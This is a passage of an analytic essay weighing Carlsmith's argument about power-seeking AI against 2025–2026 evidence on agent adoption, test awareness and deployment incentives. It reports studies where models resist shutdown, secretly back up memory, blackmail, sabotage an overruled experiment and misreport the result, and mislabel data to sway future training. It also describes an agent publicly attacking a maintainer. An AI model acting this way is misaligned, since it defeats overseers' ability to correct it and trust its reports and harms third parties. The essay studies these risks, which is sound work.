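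They also found that a model's response to one wording of a request is a poor guide to its response to another. They had a language model rephrase each harmful request 25 times, without designing the new wordings to trick the model being tested. For one request, rephrasing raised the probability that Microsoft's Phi-4 would comply from about one in a million to 19%, which a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed.

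Angell and colleagues' method requires access to a model's internal workings, but the method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only prompts and responses. The researchers generate a set of prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme behavior, generate more prompts like those, and repeat. If each round keeps the most extreme tenth, four rounds reach behavior that occurs on one prompt in 10,000. They used this to measure how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, produce wastefully long answers. But they generate their prompts by a mathematical procedure unrelated to what users type, and they warn against reading the results as estimates of how common the behavior is in deployment. For a claim about practical alignment, a rough probability over the inputs a system receives in deployment is more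 useful than a precise one over other inputs.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address the next step, from a small test to a large deployment. For each query, they measure the probability that the model will show a certain behavior. A test set of 1,000 queries might produce no failures, even though some queries were much more likely to produce one than others. The highest of these probabilities tends to rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows.

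Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, the negative logarithm of the worst query's probability, −log p, shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose the worst query in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 1%. Then −log p falls from about 6.9 to about 4.6, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives about 3.1 for the worst query in 10,000, or a probability of about 4.6%. Another division gives about 13% for the worst in 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in their test set and extrapolate to larger numbers of queries.

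Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 misuse attempts, based on only 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of forecasts were that close, and about a third were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

They also tried the method on behavior close to power-seeking. They had a Claude model write 100,000 sets of instructions assigning an AI assistant to jobs in fields such as sales and medicine. The assistant then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option would increase its power, keep it from going offline, or move its weights to an outside location. The forecasts of its highest probability of choosing such an option were off by 0.05 on average, and by 0.14 on the questions that matter most, where no instructions in the test set had made that option the more likely answer.

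These inputs were contrived, and a model that picks the power-seeking option on a questionnaire might not act that way with real tools. Jones and colleagues never forecast further than a thousandfold increase in queries. They also assumed that test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, so their method accounts for the larger number of queries in deployment but not for differences in the kinds of queries.

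### Experiments on power-seeking

In *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, Hadshar (2023) found no public example of an AI system seeking power in misaligned ways. Hadshar found strong evidence that AI systems exploit badly specified goals, but the case for power-seeking rested on conceptual arguments and formal proofs. One explanation at the time was that existing systems didn't pursue goals consistently enough to show power-seeking.

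In its 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, Anthropic put models from several companies in fictional workplaces, gave them a goal, and created situations in which they could protect the goal or themselves by doing something clearly wrong. Some models blackmailed a person to avoid being shut down, which is power-seeking on any reading of Carlsmith's list. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs on average across three scenarios of this type. These results show that the models were not fully PS-aligned. They are much weaker evidence about practical alignment, because the researchers designed the inputs to make misbehavior tempting, and few deployed assistants will come across compromising information about the person who is about to shut them down.

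An explicit goal seems to matter a great deal. *SchemeArena* (2026) reports that adding a long-term goal to the instructions raised the rate of scheming, or covertly pursuing such a goal, to between 74% and 81% in four older models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The scenarios were again artificial, but companies do routinely give their agents goals. The result also fits Carlsmith's prediction, which applies only when a system is planning toward an objective.

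Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, looked for similar failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI agent working on a research project at an AI company objects to an experiment that it thinks will take away another model's ability to refuse consent. The project leader overrules the objection. The researchers ran this scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. In one run, it secretly made the procedure ineffective, reported success, and admitted the truth only when the project leader asked direct questions. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid theirs, but each openly blocked or changed the work without permission in at least two runs.

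Gemini's behavior was clearly unintended. It was also unlikely to be a mistake, because Gemini's written reasoning described the decision as final and then looked for a subtle way around it. Whether Gemini was seeking power is more debatable. It took control of a decision that its operators had reserved for themselves and misled them about it, but it gained nothing that would have outlasted the experiment.

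A shutdown scenario produced a clearer case. Gemini had instructions to comply if the operator shut it down. When the operator began to do so, Gemini published a backup of its memory files, and when told to remove the backup, it secretly made another. Making backup copies and resisting shutdown are both on Carlsmith's list. Lynch and colleagues don't report how often Gemini did this.

Another of their scenarios gave models the chance to leak confidential information about a misreported safety test at an AI company. Models sent such information outside the company in only 9 of 260 runs, and six of the 13 models never did. By the rule of three, a model that never leaked in 20 runs could still leak about 15% of the time in that scenario.

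Lynch and colleagues themselves stress another weakness of the rates in all these scenarios. They found the scenarios by searching for failures and revising the details until some model misbehaved. So the rates don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use, and a model may have scored well only because the researchers spent less effort looking for its weak points.

In their simplest and most informative experiment, the researchers asked models to judge whether another AI had followed its operator's instructions. The AI had always refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". The researchers varied only what they told the judge about how the label would affect the training of future models. When told that a "non-compliant" label would help train such refusals away, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74.4% of the time. When told that the label would no longer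 have this effect and that a "compliant" label would count against the behavior it described, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, the rate fell from 85.6% to 16.7%.

A judge that had merely misunderstood the question would have made about as many mistakes in both conditions. The difference is good evidence that the wrong labels came from the models' goals, which is the hardest thing to establish under Carlsmith's definition. The models were also trying to influence the training of future AI systems without permission, which is a modest form of power. Models from other companies gave far fewer wrong labels, but the researchers had chosen the kind of refusals that Claude models tend to care about.

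This experiment is more relevant to practical alignment than the blackmail scenarios, because AI companies use models to label training data. The inputs were still somewhat contrived, since the researchers selected the cases and spelled out the consequences. Stricter instructions cut Mythos Preview's wrong labels to 6.7%, mostly because it declined to give a label. With the original instructions and an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label 16.7% of the time.

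### How test results mislead

A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured this for GPT-5.2 in 2026. They showed records of its behavior to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for metagaming, their term for reasoning about how somebody will oversee or score its behavior.

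| Source of the inputs | Separate copy called it a test | Model wrote that it was in a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every traditional test when asked, but it said so unprompted much less often. It seems to have recognized most of the tests from obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions. The simulated deployments were about as hard to recognize as real conversations, which is a strong reason to prefer the simulations for judging alignment in practice.

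Models may also recognize tests more often as training goes on. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that one model showed awareness of being tested at a rate of 2% early in a training run and 20.6% late in the same run. OpenAI has acknowledged that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they suspect a test. A model that thinks the situation isn't real might become more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because nobody can get hurt. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sabotaged the experiment most often, also wrote most often that the situation might be a test, in 12 of its 20 runs. It hid its interference in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. With so few runs, we can't tell whether the suspicion made any difference.

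The second possibility is close to role-play. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude read the blackmail scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on how AIs behave in fiction. They found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in one of the scenarios had a name other than Claude. They also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave admirably, which cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% even though the stories had nothing to do with blackmail.

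If this explanation is right, the blackmail was weaker evidence of a settled motive than it seemed. But a system that seeks power only when it thinks it is in a story could still be practically PS-misaligned if it sometimes mistakes real situations for stories. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude models kept treating the real internet as a simulation while they broke into other organizations' computers. Predicting damage requires knowing whether the system will mistake a real situation for fiction, and a test that looks like fiction can't measure this.

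Tests also become less useful once developers train on them. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios resembling the blackmail test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the AI did the right thing. The misbehavior rate fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included the AI's ethical reasons, it fell to about 3%. But this training did little for the model's behavior in quite different situations. When the researchers instead trained the model to advise users on ethical dilemmas, it got the same score on the original test with far less training material and did better on a broader assessment.

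Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, on artificial scenarios like those in the blackmail test, where it almost never blackmailed anyone. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, so the blackmail test alone would have made it look safer than it was.

Publishing a test can also make its results harder to interpret, because models that pass may have become safer or may only have learned about the test. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on a method for improving models' ethical reasoning, reports a replication of two of Anthropic's published scenarios, on blackmail and corporate espionage. Every model clearly refused in the espionage scenario. In the blackmail scenario, the models either refused or gave unfinished answers that seemed to be heading toward a refusal. The paper concludes that a real test would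 need harder and less public scenarios.

Inputs can also change after release for ordinary reasons. Users find new tasks, developers connect new tools, and a more capable model attracts people who want more from it. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show that the forecasts would hold if a model's capabilities suddenly expanded. This is a serious gap for power-seeking, since a new permission may be what makes seeking power worthwhile.

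### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, can provide evidence that isn't available from the model's behavior. Anthropic used it to investigate whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stopped blackmailing people partly because it recognized the test. Lynch and colleagues report that the rate of blackmail rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with being tested and reran the original scenario.

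The model's good behavior therefore depended at least partly on something that would be missing in real use, and we could not have known this from the score of zero. The 7% comes from the same contrived scenario, though, and suppressing part of a model's internal activity might have side effects. The figure is more a reason to distrust the zero than an estimate of the model's behavior in deployment.

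*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, another talk published by FAR.AI, cites this work on Sonnet 4.5 as an influence on a different team's decision to focus on safety problems that it can test on current models. Anthropic's own team made a similar change in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it would move away from trying to explain neural networks completely and toward safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. The team had found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms, but translating internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already uses such tools as the basis for some of its monitors on deployed models, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

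Even an imperfect monitor could help with two of the problems described above. It might catch failures that graders miss because the model's answer looks innocent, so each clean test would be stronger evidence against power-seeking. It could also help show whether a forbidden action was a mistake or deliberate, by revealing whether the model had recognized that the action was forbidden. But a monitor can examine only what the model does with the inputs it gets, so there may be nothing to detect if the dangerous situation never comes up in testing.

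### Watching for a real case

After release, real inputs are no longer scarce. People send language models billions of queries a day, so a popular model could quickly receive thirty million inputs from exactly the distribution it faces in deployment. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest probability of misbehavior seen so far, as a warning of how close a model is to its first failure. This works well for failures that do limited harm, but poorly for the kind Carlsmith worries about, because the first one might be impossible to undo.

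One incident may already be an example of practical PS-misalignment. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous AI agent that submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. After a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing his decision. The agent was running on OpenClaw, software that gives a language model broad permissions and tools. No researcher had set up the situation, and rejected code is an ordinary input for a coding agent.

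To confirm the case, we would need to know what the agent's owner had told it to do. If the owner had asked for the attack, or had told the agent to get its code accepted by any means, the behavior might count as intended. If not, the agent seems to have tried to gain influence over a person illegitimately, in pursuit of a poorly constrained objective. That would be stronger evidence of misaligned power-seeking than most of the cases Anthropic reported in October 2026, in which Claude mainly worked around restrictions to finish a task. It would be enough to make the agent practically PS-misaligned, even though it only published a nasty article about one man.

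## Judging the premise that planning systems will be in demand

The agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer could do so because somebody chose to run it with broad permissions and tools. Premise 2 is about why people make such choices. Carlsmith claims that once APS systems are feasible, there will be strong incentives to build them.

Carlsmith needs this premise because his reason for expecting power-seeking applies only to systems that plan toward objectives and understand what power could do for them. If power-seeking came with intelligence alone, the premise would hardly matter, since the demand for capable systems such as artificial chemists would be enough to get power-seekers built. But if AI systems came to outperform us at everything important only as a vast collection of predictors and classifiers that never plan, the instrumental convergence hypothesis would apply to none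 of them, and neither would premises 3 and 4. Carlsmith takes it for granted that people will want to automate advanced capabilities, but he still has to show that they will use strategically aware planners to do it.

Carlsmith words the premise in two ways. His report's introduction refers to incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but the final section, where he gives the premise 80%, refers only to incentives to "build" them. A laboratory might build such a system for research and never release it. Doubt that anyone would want to release one therefore counts against this premise under the first wording and against premise 4 under the second, but not against both.

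### Three grounds for the premise

Carlsmith's main argument for this premise is that these systems would be useful. Planning is a powerful way to get a specific result in a complicated, unfamiliar environment that allows little trial and error. A company can't launch the same product a thousand times to find out what works, so it has to predict the results of its actions. Strategic awareness helps because such tasks involve other people, and anyone who wants an AI for business or military strategy needs one that recognizes the available sources of power. Even a system that only answers questions might do better by planning which data to gather and which lines of reasoning to follow.

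The second reason is that available techniques may produce planners even for tasks that don't need them. Developers lack the data to train a separate system for every useful task, and it may be more efficient to train one general system that understands how the world works and then adapt it. Training on huge amounts of internet text also makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own situation.

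Finally, planning and strategic awareness may arise as by-products of making systems more sophisticated. A system that learns to predict text might start planning internally because planning improves its predictions, and its designers might be unable to tell. A system might also infer strategically important facts from information that looked harmless to the people who supplied it.

The second and third grounds support the premise only because Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a broad sense. If people pay a lot for tables and the only wood available, or the cheapest, is flammable, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if customers would pay as much or more for tables that don't burn. In the same way, there are incentives to build APS systems if customers want their software debugged and the cheapest system that can do it also happens to understand what resisting a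 shutdown would lead to.

This makes the premise easier to establish, since nobody has to want strategic awareness, but it also makes the incentives less secure. If somebody found a cheap fire-resistant wood, the incentive to make flammable tables would disappear, even though people would want tables as much as before.

### Specialized and modular alternatives

Carlsmith takes several objections to the premise seriously. Translating languages and classifying proteins don't seem to require strategic planning, at least at the level of performance AI had reached in 2021, and perhaps most valuable tasks are like this. Specialized systems have advantages, as specialized factory workers do, and may have less need to plan. The dangers of APS systems are a reason to build something else, and so is the possibility that they would deserve moral concern. In any case, he expected many other kinds of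 AI to exist alongside APS systems.

Carlsmith is also wary of his own intuitions about what tasks require. It seems to him that people have often been wrong to argue that AI systems will need a capability for some task because humans use it. Self-driving cars in 2021 had little broad understanding of what was going on, though one might have expected driving to require it. His other examples, writing complex code and playing StarCraft, are weaker because it was unclear whether the systems that did them were planning.

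The most interesting alternative is to divide planning among separate systems. For example, a company could automate its chief executive's long-term planning with four systems, none of which aims to increase the company's earnings. The first predicts how a plan would affect earnings, and the second generates plans that the first predicts will raise them. The third predicts whether a panel of human judges would consider a plan legal and ethical, and the fourth divides the plan into tasks for other systems.

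Together, though, the modules make and carry out strategic plans toward an objective, as their designers intended, so Carlsmith counts the whole as an APS system. Modularity counts against premise 2 only if the modules together don't plan, as would be the case if the company used the earnings forecasts but left its executives to devise and carry out the plans.

Modules make it easier to include people in the process. A panel of human judges could replace the third system and reject bad plans. But Carlsmith expects pressure to remove such people as AI gets faster and they slow it down. He also notes that a person whose work doesn't meaningfully constrain the system may make no difference anyway.

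### How much people use agents

In 2021, Carlsmith thought the lack of strategic planning in existing AI systems might be a clue to which kinds of systems would be economically important. Five years later, existing systems suggest that those that plan will be important. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, agents that inspect files, run commands and change things on a user's behalf, have both become large businesses.

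The OpenAI study *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. It had reached 20 million by August, according to the Chinese business report *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (Huxiu, 2026). Some of the increase is probably due to OpenAI merging Codex into ChatGPT. Revenue is more direct evidence of an incentive to build these systems. Huxiu puts Claude Code's annualized revenue at about $2.5 billion in February and more than $14 billion in June, though its growth slowed sharply over the summer.

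Most people were still not using agents in June. Of the individuals who had used either ChatGPT or Codex in the previous four weeks, fewer than 1% had used Codex. Among users with business accounts, 17.3% had used Codex, and it generated 63.3% of the two products' output tokens. For OpenAI's own staff, it generated 99.8%. Johnston and colleagues caution that OpenAI is an unusually favorable environment, where people know the models well and can use them without limits. Given the August total, the figure for individuals is probably also out of date.

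OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) describes a change from single interactions to long tasks that users delegate. OpenAI is advertising its product, but the statement is still good evidence of what the company wants to build.

Software accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through Anthropic's developer interface, according to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. But use of OpenAI's Codex has grown faster among people who aren't developers. Axios' *Office workers drive OpenAI's Codex growth* (2026) describes a researcher named Hall who had Codex update one of his papers. It gathered new data, ran the analyses and drafted the text with little prompting. A graduate student checked the work and found that Codex had missed some data and coded some of it wrongly. Hall concluded that it needed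 close supervision by someone at the level of a Ph.D. student.

### How long the tasks are

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by timing people, then has an agent attempt the same tasks several times. It fits a curve on which the agent's chance of success falls as the human time t rises:

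P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β determines how steeply the chance falls, and h is the "50% time horizon", the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

This number has risen quickly. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that the best measured model in January had a horizon of about five hours, and that her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too low. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6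 months. At that rate, a five-hour horizon grows to forty hours, or one working week, in about eleven months, which is consistent with the rise since January.

The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's earlier data, allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in those task times as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 40-hour horizon could then be 17 hours or 92. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours,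 although both are tenfold increases.

The horizon also measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long agents work alone. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The tasks in that version were mostly self-contained software problems with clear criteria for success, and the human times came from skilled people who were new to the project.

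These long tasks are good evidence of planning because of how METR defines them. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour math problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them separately. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair exposes another fault. An agent that keeps adjusting its actions to reach a distant result seems to meet Carlsmith's definition of planning, even if it lacks the capability humans would use for the task. The definition doesn't require any particular algorithm.

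### Whether deployed agents are APS systems

Agents have to meet all three APS conditions, and the evidence is uneven.

**Advanced capabilities.** A time horizon compares agents with competent professionals, while Carlsmith's condition refers to the best humans. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides more relevant evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Agents do less well when success depends on judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse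 than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. But a system can be weak in some fields and still meet Carlsmith's condition, and premise 2 assumes that sufficiently capable systems are feasible.

**Agentic planning.** Choosing the means to somebody else's end counts as planning in Carlsmith's sense, and his definition includes systems that have no objective until they get a task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses "planning" more narrowly, for deciding what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished. It reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made about 70% of these planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Claude mostly chose which files to change and which commands to run, which is also planning in Carlsmith's sense, so the 70% figure is not good evidence against this condition. The study also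 covered only interactive sessions, and agents that run without a person typing instructions may well make a larger share of the decisions.

None of these usage studies measures strategic awareness. The best evidence for it comes from tests by Lynch and colleagues, in which Gemini resisted a shutdown and Claude models tried to influence future training. So at least some models can plan with this kind of knowledge, though an agent tidying a spreadsheet may never have reason to.

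### What remains of Carlsmith's doubt

Carlsmith's 20% doubt came mainly from the possibility that combining planning with strategic awareness isn't very useful. Specialized or modular systems might perform most tasks, or neural networks might perform them without the kind of planning that matters for predicting power-seeking.

We can now drop much of this doubt. Millions of people pay for systems that pursue goals over many steps, and the products they chose are general models that the same customer can use for code, documents and data analysis. Modularity hasn't displaced planning either. More than 10% of Codex users run three or more agents at once at some point each week, and each of those agents does its own planning.

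The evidence is much weaker for strategic awareness. Customers pay to have work done, and the awareness probably comes from how developers train the models, so this part of the premise depends on the second ground and on there being no cheap alternative. It is also uncertain whether agents that repair software plan robustly enough to pursue opportunities for power. A reader who requires this of an APS system can't count every Codex subscription as demand for one.

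Demand for full automation is uncertain too. Anthropic estimated in February that people were involved in some way in 73% of the actions agents took through its developer interface. The median stretch of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasted longer than about 45 minutes. Anthropic concluded that the models could handle more autonomy than people gave them.

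This may be only a delay. Experienced users let Claude Code act without asking for approval in over 40% of sessions, versus about 20% for new users. But they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%, so they seem to want an agent they can supervise without approving every step. If that lasts, people may keep making the decisions about long-term strategy themselves, where Carlsmith's argument from usefulness is strongest.

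Even if premise 2 were certain, it would show only that people want planning systems, not that they want misaligned ones or that the systems they get will be misaligned. Hall wanted his paper updated correctly, and a company that hires an agent to repair its software does not want one that copies itself to another server. Demand does increase the number of inputs, however. If 20 million people each gave an agent ten tasks a week, and each task independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of leading it to seek power in a misaligned way, the chance of at least one such case each week would be about 18%.

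## Judging the premise that misaligned systems will be deployed and do great harm

Premise 4 claims that deployed APS systems will seek power in misaligned ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. This is a much stronger claim than that misaligned power-seeking will occur, because an agent could seek power somewhere in the world every week or so and do very little damage. Carlsmith gave the premise a probability of 65%, assuming the first three premises are true.

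Part of the premise is true by definition: a system that would be practically PS-misaligned if deployed will receive at least one bad input once it is deployed. It is still an open question whether anyone will deploy such systems and whether the damage will be that great. Premise 3 settles neither question, because people could respond to the difficulty of alignment by waiting until they can build aligned systems.

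### What the trillion-dollar threshold excludes

The definition of misaligned power-seeking covers many minor cases, such as a police robot that pins down the wrong person and lets go when told to. The $1 trillion damage threshold keeps such cases from making premise 4 true on their own. Carlsmith cites damage estimates of about $160 billion for Hurricane Katrina, $770 billion for Chernobyl, and $16 trillion for Covid-19 in the United States.

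If an incident like the attack on the matplotlib maintainer cost $10,000 on average, mostly in people's time, it would take 100 million such incidents to reach $1 trillion. If agents carried out ten billion tasks a year and sought power on one in a million of them, the resulting 10,000 incidents would have to cost an average of $100 million each to reach that threshold within a year. Power-seeking therefore has to be either extremely common or quite severe to reach $1 trillion, and a system can be practically PS-misaligned without its behavior being either.

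One weakness of the threshold is that Carlsmith sets no time limit except 2070, so losses of $25 billion a year would satisfy the premise after forty years. Society might come to accept such losses as a regular cost of doing business, as it does with fraud. Carlsmith probably means more concentrated losses, since he calls failures on this scale "major mistakes" that people will have strong incentives to prevent. A reader who accepts premise 4 only because small losses add up should be careful with premise 5, because steady financial losses are poor evidence that AI systems will go on to disempower humanity.

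### The aircraft objection

A technology that is hard to make safe doesn't necessarily hurt many people. Carlsmith points out that if nobody could build planes that reliably stayed in the air, we would see people not flying, especially after the first accidents, rather than constant crashes. Similarly, if developers can't give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, we should expect them to have trouble selling the robots, not the robots to kill large numbers of cats.

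Companies also pay heavily for failures. The 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing an estimated $20 billion directly and tens of billions more in canceled orders. People who might be killed by something they create, such as a doomsday virus, have an even stronger reason to be careful.

Carlsmith accepts that few people will knowingly deploy a system that is obviously useless or out of control. He worries more about systems that do valuable work and behave well throughout testing. The 737 MAX was a product of this kind. Airlines bought it, passengers boarded it, and most regulators grounded it only after the second crash.

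The objection also depends on who gets hurt. Passengers die in plane crashes, so they have a reason to avoid flying. But the matplotlib maintainer wasn't using the agent that attacked him, and the Philadelphia police hadn't asked Claude for a tip. If the victims are mostly outsiders, customers can keep using a dangerous system at little risk to themselves.

### How developers decide

Carlsmith considers a group of decision-makers, at a company or in a government, who control a system that is in fact practically PS-misaligned. He separates what they believe about the system from the costs and benefits they expect if it is aligned and if it isn't. One can write his model as an inequality. Let q be the probability they give to misalignment, A the value to them of deploying an aligned system, M the value of deploying a misaligned one, and W the value of their best alternative, such as running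 more tests. They deploy the system if

(1 − q)A + qM > W.

Carlsmith doesn't assume anyone will actually do this calculation. The accuracy of q depends on how hard the decision-makers have looked for problems, how well they can predict what the system will encounter, how much experience they have with earlier failures, and whether the system has deceived them. The benefits include profit, national power, scientific credit and cures for diseases. Decision-makers can get some of these even from a misaligned system, since it may earn money before it seeks power. They may also expect to contain any power-seeking, or expect it to be rare.

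Suppose a company would gain $10 billion from an aligned system and lose $50 billion, everything it has, from a misaligned one. Waiting is worth $2 billion. The company will deploy the system if it thinks the chance of misalignment is below about 13%.

Carlsmith highlights four factors that make a bad deployment more likely. One is externalities (costs that fall on other people) combined with competition. In his example, society would gain $100 billion if a company deployed an aligned system, lose $1 trillion if it deployed a misaligned one, and gain $20 billion if it waited. Deploying is then better for society than waiting only if the chance of misalignment is below about 7%. If the company puts the chance at 10%, it will still deploy, even though society would be better off if it waited.

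Competition makes this worse. If the company would lose customers to a rival by waiting, and so lose $5 billion instead of earning $2 billion, it will accept any chance of misalignment below 25%. The company then puts the same pressure on its rivals. Carlsmith notes that such models don't settle what happens in practice. Drug companies also gain from being first, but regulation, liability and market forces seem to have prevented a race to the bottom on safety.

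Carlsmith compares the externalities to those of climate change, but a large AI disaster could quickly reach the people responsible, while most of the harm from carbon emissions falls on others, and later. This should make developers more careful than polluters. However, each deployment may add only a little to the overall risk, and plenty of people have knowingly risked their lives for power, glory or a scientific discovery.

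The usefulness of misaligned systems is another risk factor, and Carlsmith illustrates it with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much smarter than humans. Scientists keep them in a laboratory and reward them with food and entertainment for solving problems. The chimpanzees can design vaccines, find cures for cancer and plan military campaigns. They don't care about helping humans for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more food. If a new pandemic began, people would feel great pressure to use them. Some candidates would also want their help to win a Senate race, and those who refused it would tend to lose. As more people relied on the chimpanzees for more tasks, the chimpanzees would face more situations in which seizing power would benefit them.

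The chimpanzee example is persuasive about deployment because the people in it know the danger and still have good reasons to go ahead. Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees have bad objectives, so the example is not evidence about how likely AI systems are to resemble them. That evidence has to come from premise 3. *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a set of comments on his report with his replies, includes a reviewer who found the case for instrumental convergence the least convincing part. The reasons people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed that reviewer's views the most.

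Deception affects the decision through q. A system with long-term objectives may have a reason to pass every test, because deployment would give it more influence. Developers will be looking for this, and Carlsmith expects the first attempts to be as easy to spot as a child's lies. Lies by systems much smarter than their developers may be harder to detect. But he regards deception as a fairly specific behavior, since the system must have long-term objectives, expect to gain from deployment and avoid getting caught. He doesn't know how common this will be. His argument for premise 4 doesn't require deception, because developers can also misjudge an honest system or gamble on one they distrust.

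### Fifty developers

The remaining risk factor is the number of developers. Once a few can build APS systems, more will learn how, and they will differ in how cautious they are, how much they stand to gain and how well they judge risks. The reviewer likewise concluded that as more groups decide independently, it becomes more likely that at least one has misjudged the danger or has extreme preferences.

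Suppose there are fifty developers, and each has a 2% chance of recklessly releasing a misaligned system. If their decisions are independent, the chance that none does is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one reckless release is about 64%. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Chance of at least one reckless release |
|---|---|
| Fifty independent developers, 2% each | 64% |
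| Competition raises each developer's chance to 4% | 87% |
| Regulation lowers each developer's chance to 0.5% | 22% |
| Regulation makes the ten largest developers perfectly safe and doesn't affect the rest | 55% |
| All fifty rely on one safety method, which has a 2% chance of failing for everyone | 2% |

Sharing a safety method makes the biggest difference, but if the method fails, all fifty developers release misaligned systems at once, so the average number of such releases is still one. Real developers probably fall somewhere between failing independently and failing together. If each had a 1% chance of failing on its own, and a method they shared had another 1% chance of failing for all of them, the chance of at least one misaligned release would be about 40%.

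Regulating only the largest developers helps little here because all fifty developers are equally dangerous. It would help more if the largest had by far the most capable systems, since a reckless release by a small developer might then do little damage. But Carlsmith worries that developers who spend less on safety could improve their systems faster, in which case the least careful developers would have the most powerful systems.

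The calculation covers a single round of decisions. There could be dozens of rounds before 2070, and even small risks accumulate if nothing changes. But something would probably change after the first bad release, so it would be wrong to treat the rounds as independent and conclude that disaster is certain.

A reckless release also doesn't guarantee a trillion dollars of damage. A system that seeks power may fail to get it. Carlsmith points out that its hacking skill matters only relative to the defenses of its time, which other AI systems may have strengthened. It would also need computing resources, money and a way to avoid notice, and anything that requires laboratories or factories is hard to hide. Developers might also have trained out the worst behavior, such as directly harming people, without removing the tendency to seek power in milder ways. On the other hand, copies of one system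 might coordinate better than any group of humans.

### Releases in 2025 and 2026

AI companies have already released systems that they knew were misaligned to some degree. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it reported in the model's system card, a safety report, that the model often attempted blackmail in a fictional test to avoid being replaced. Anthropic judged that this was not a major new risk because the model had no consistent misaligned goals, generally preferred to behave safely, and was bad at pursuing harmful aims on its own. OpenAI also offers its current models to the public while acknowledging that they don't yet fully meet its Model Spec.

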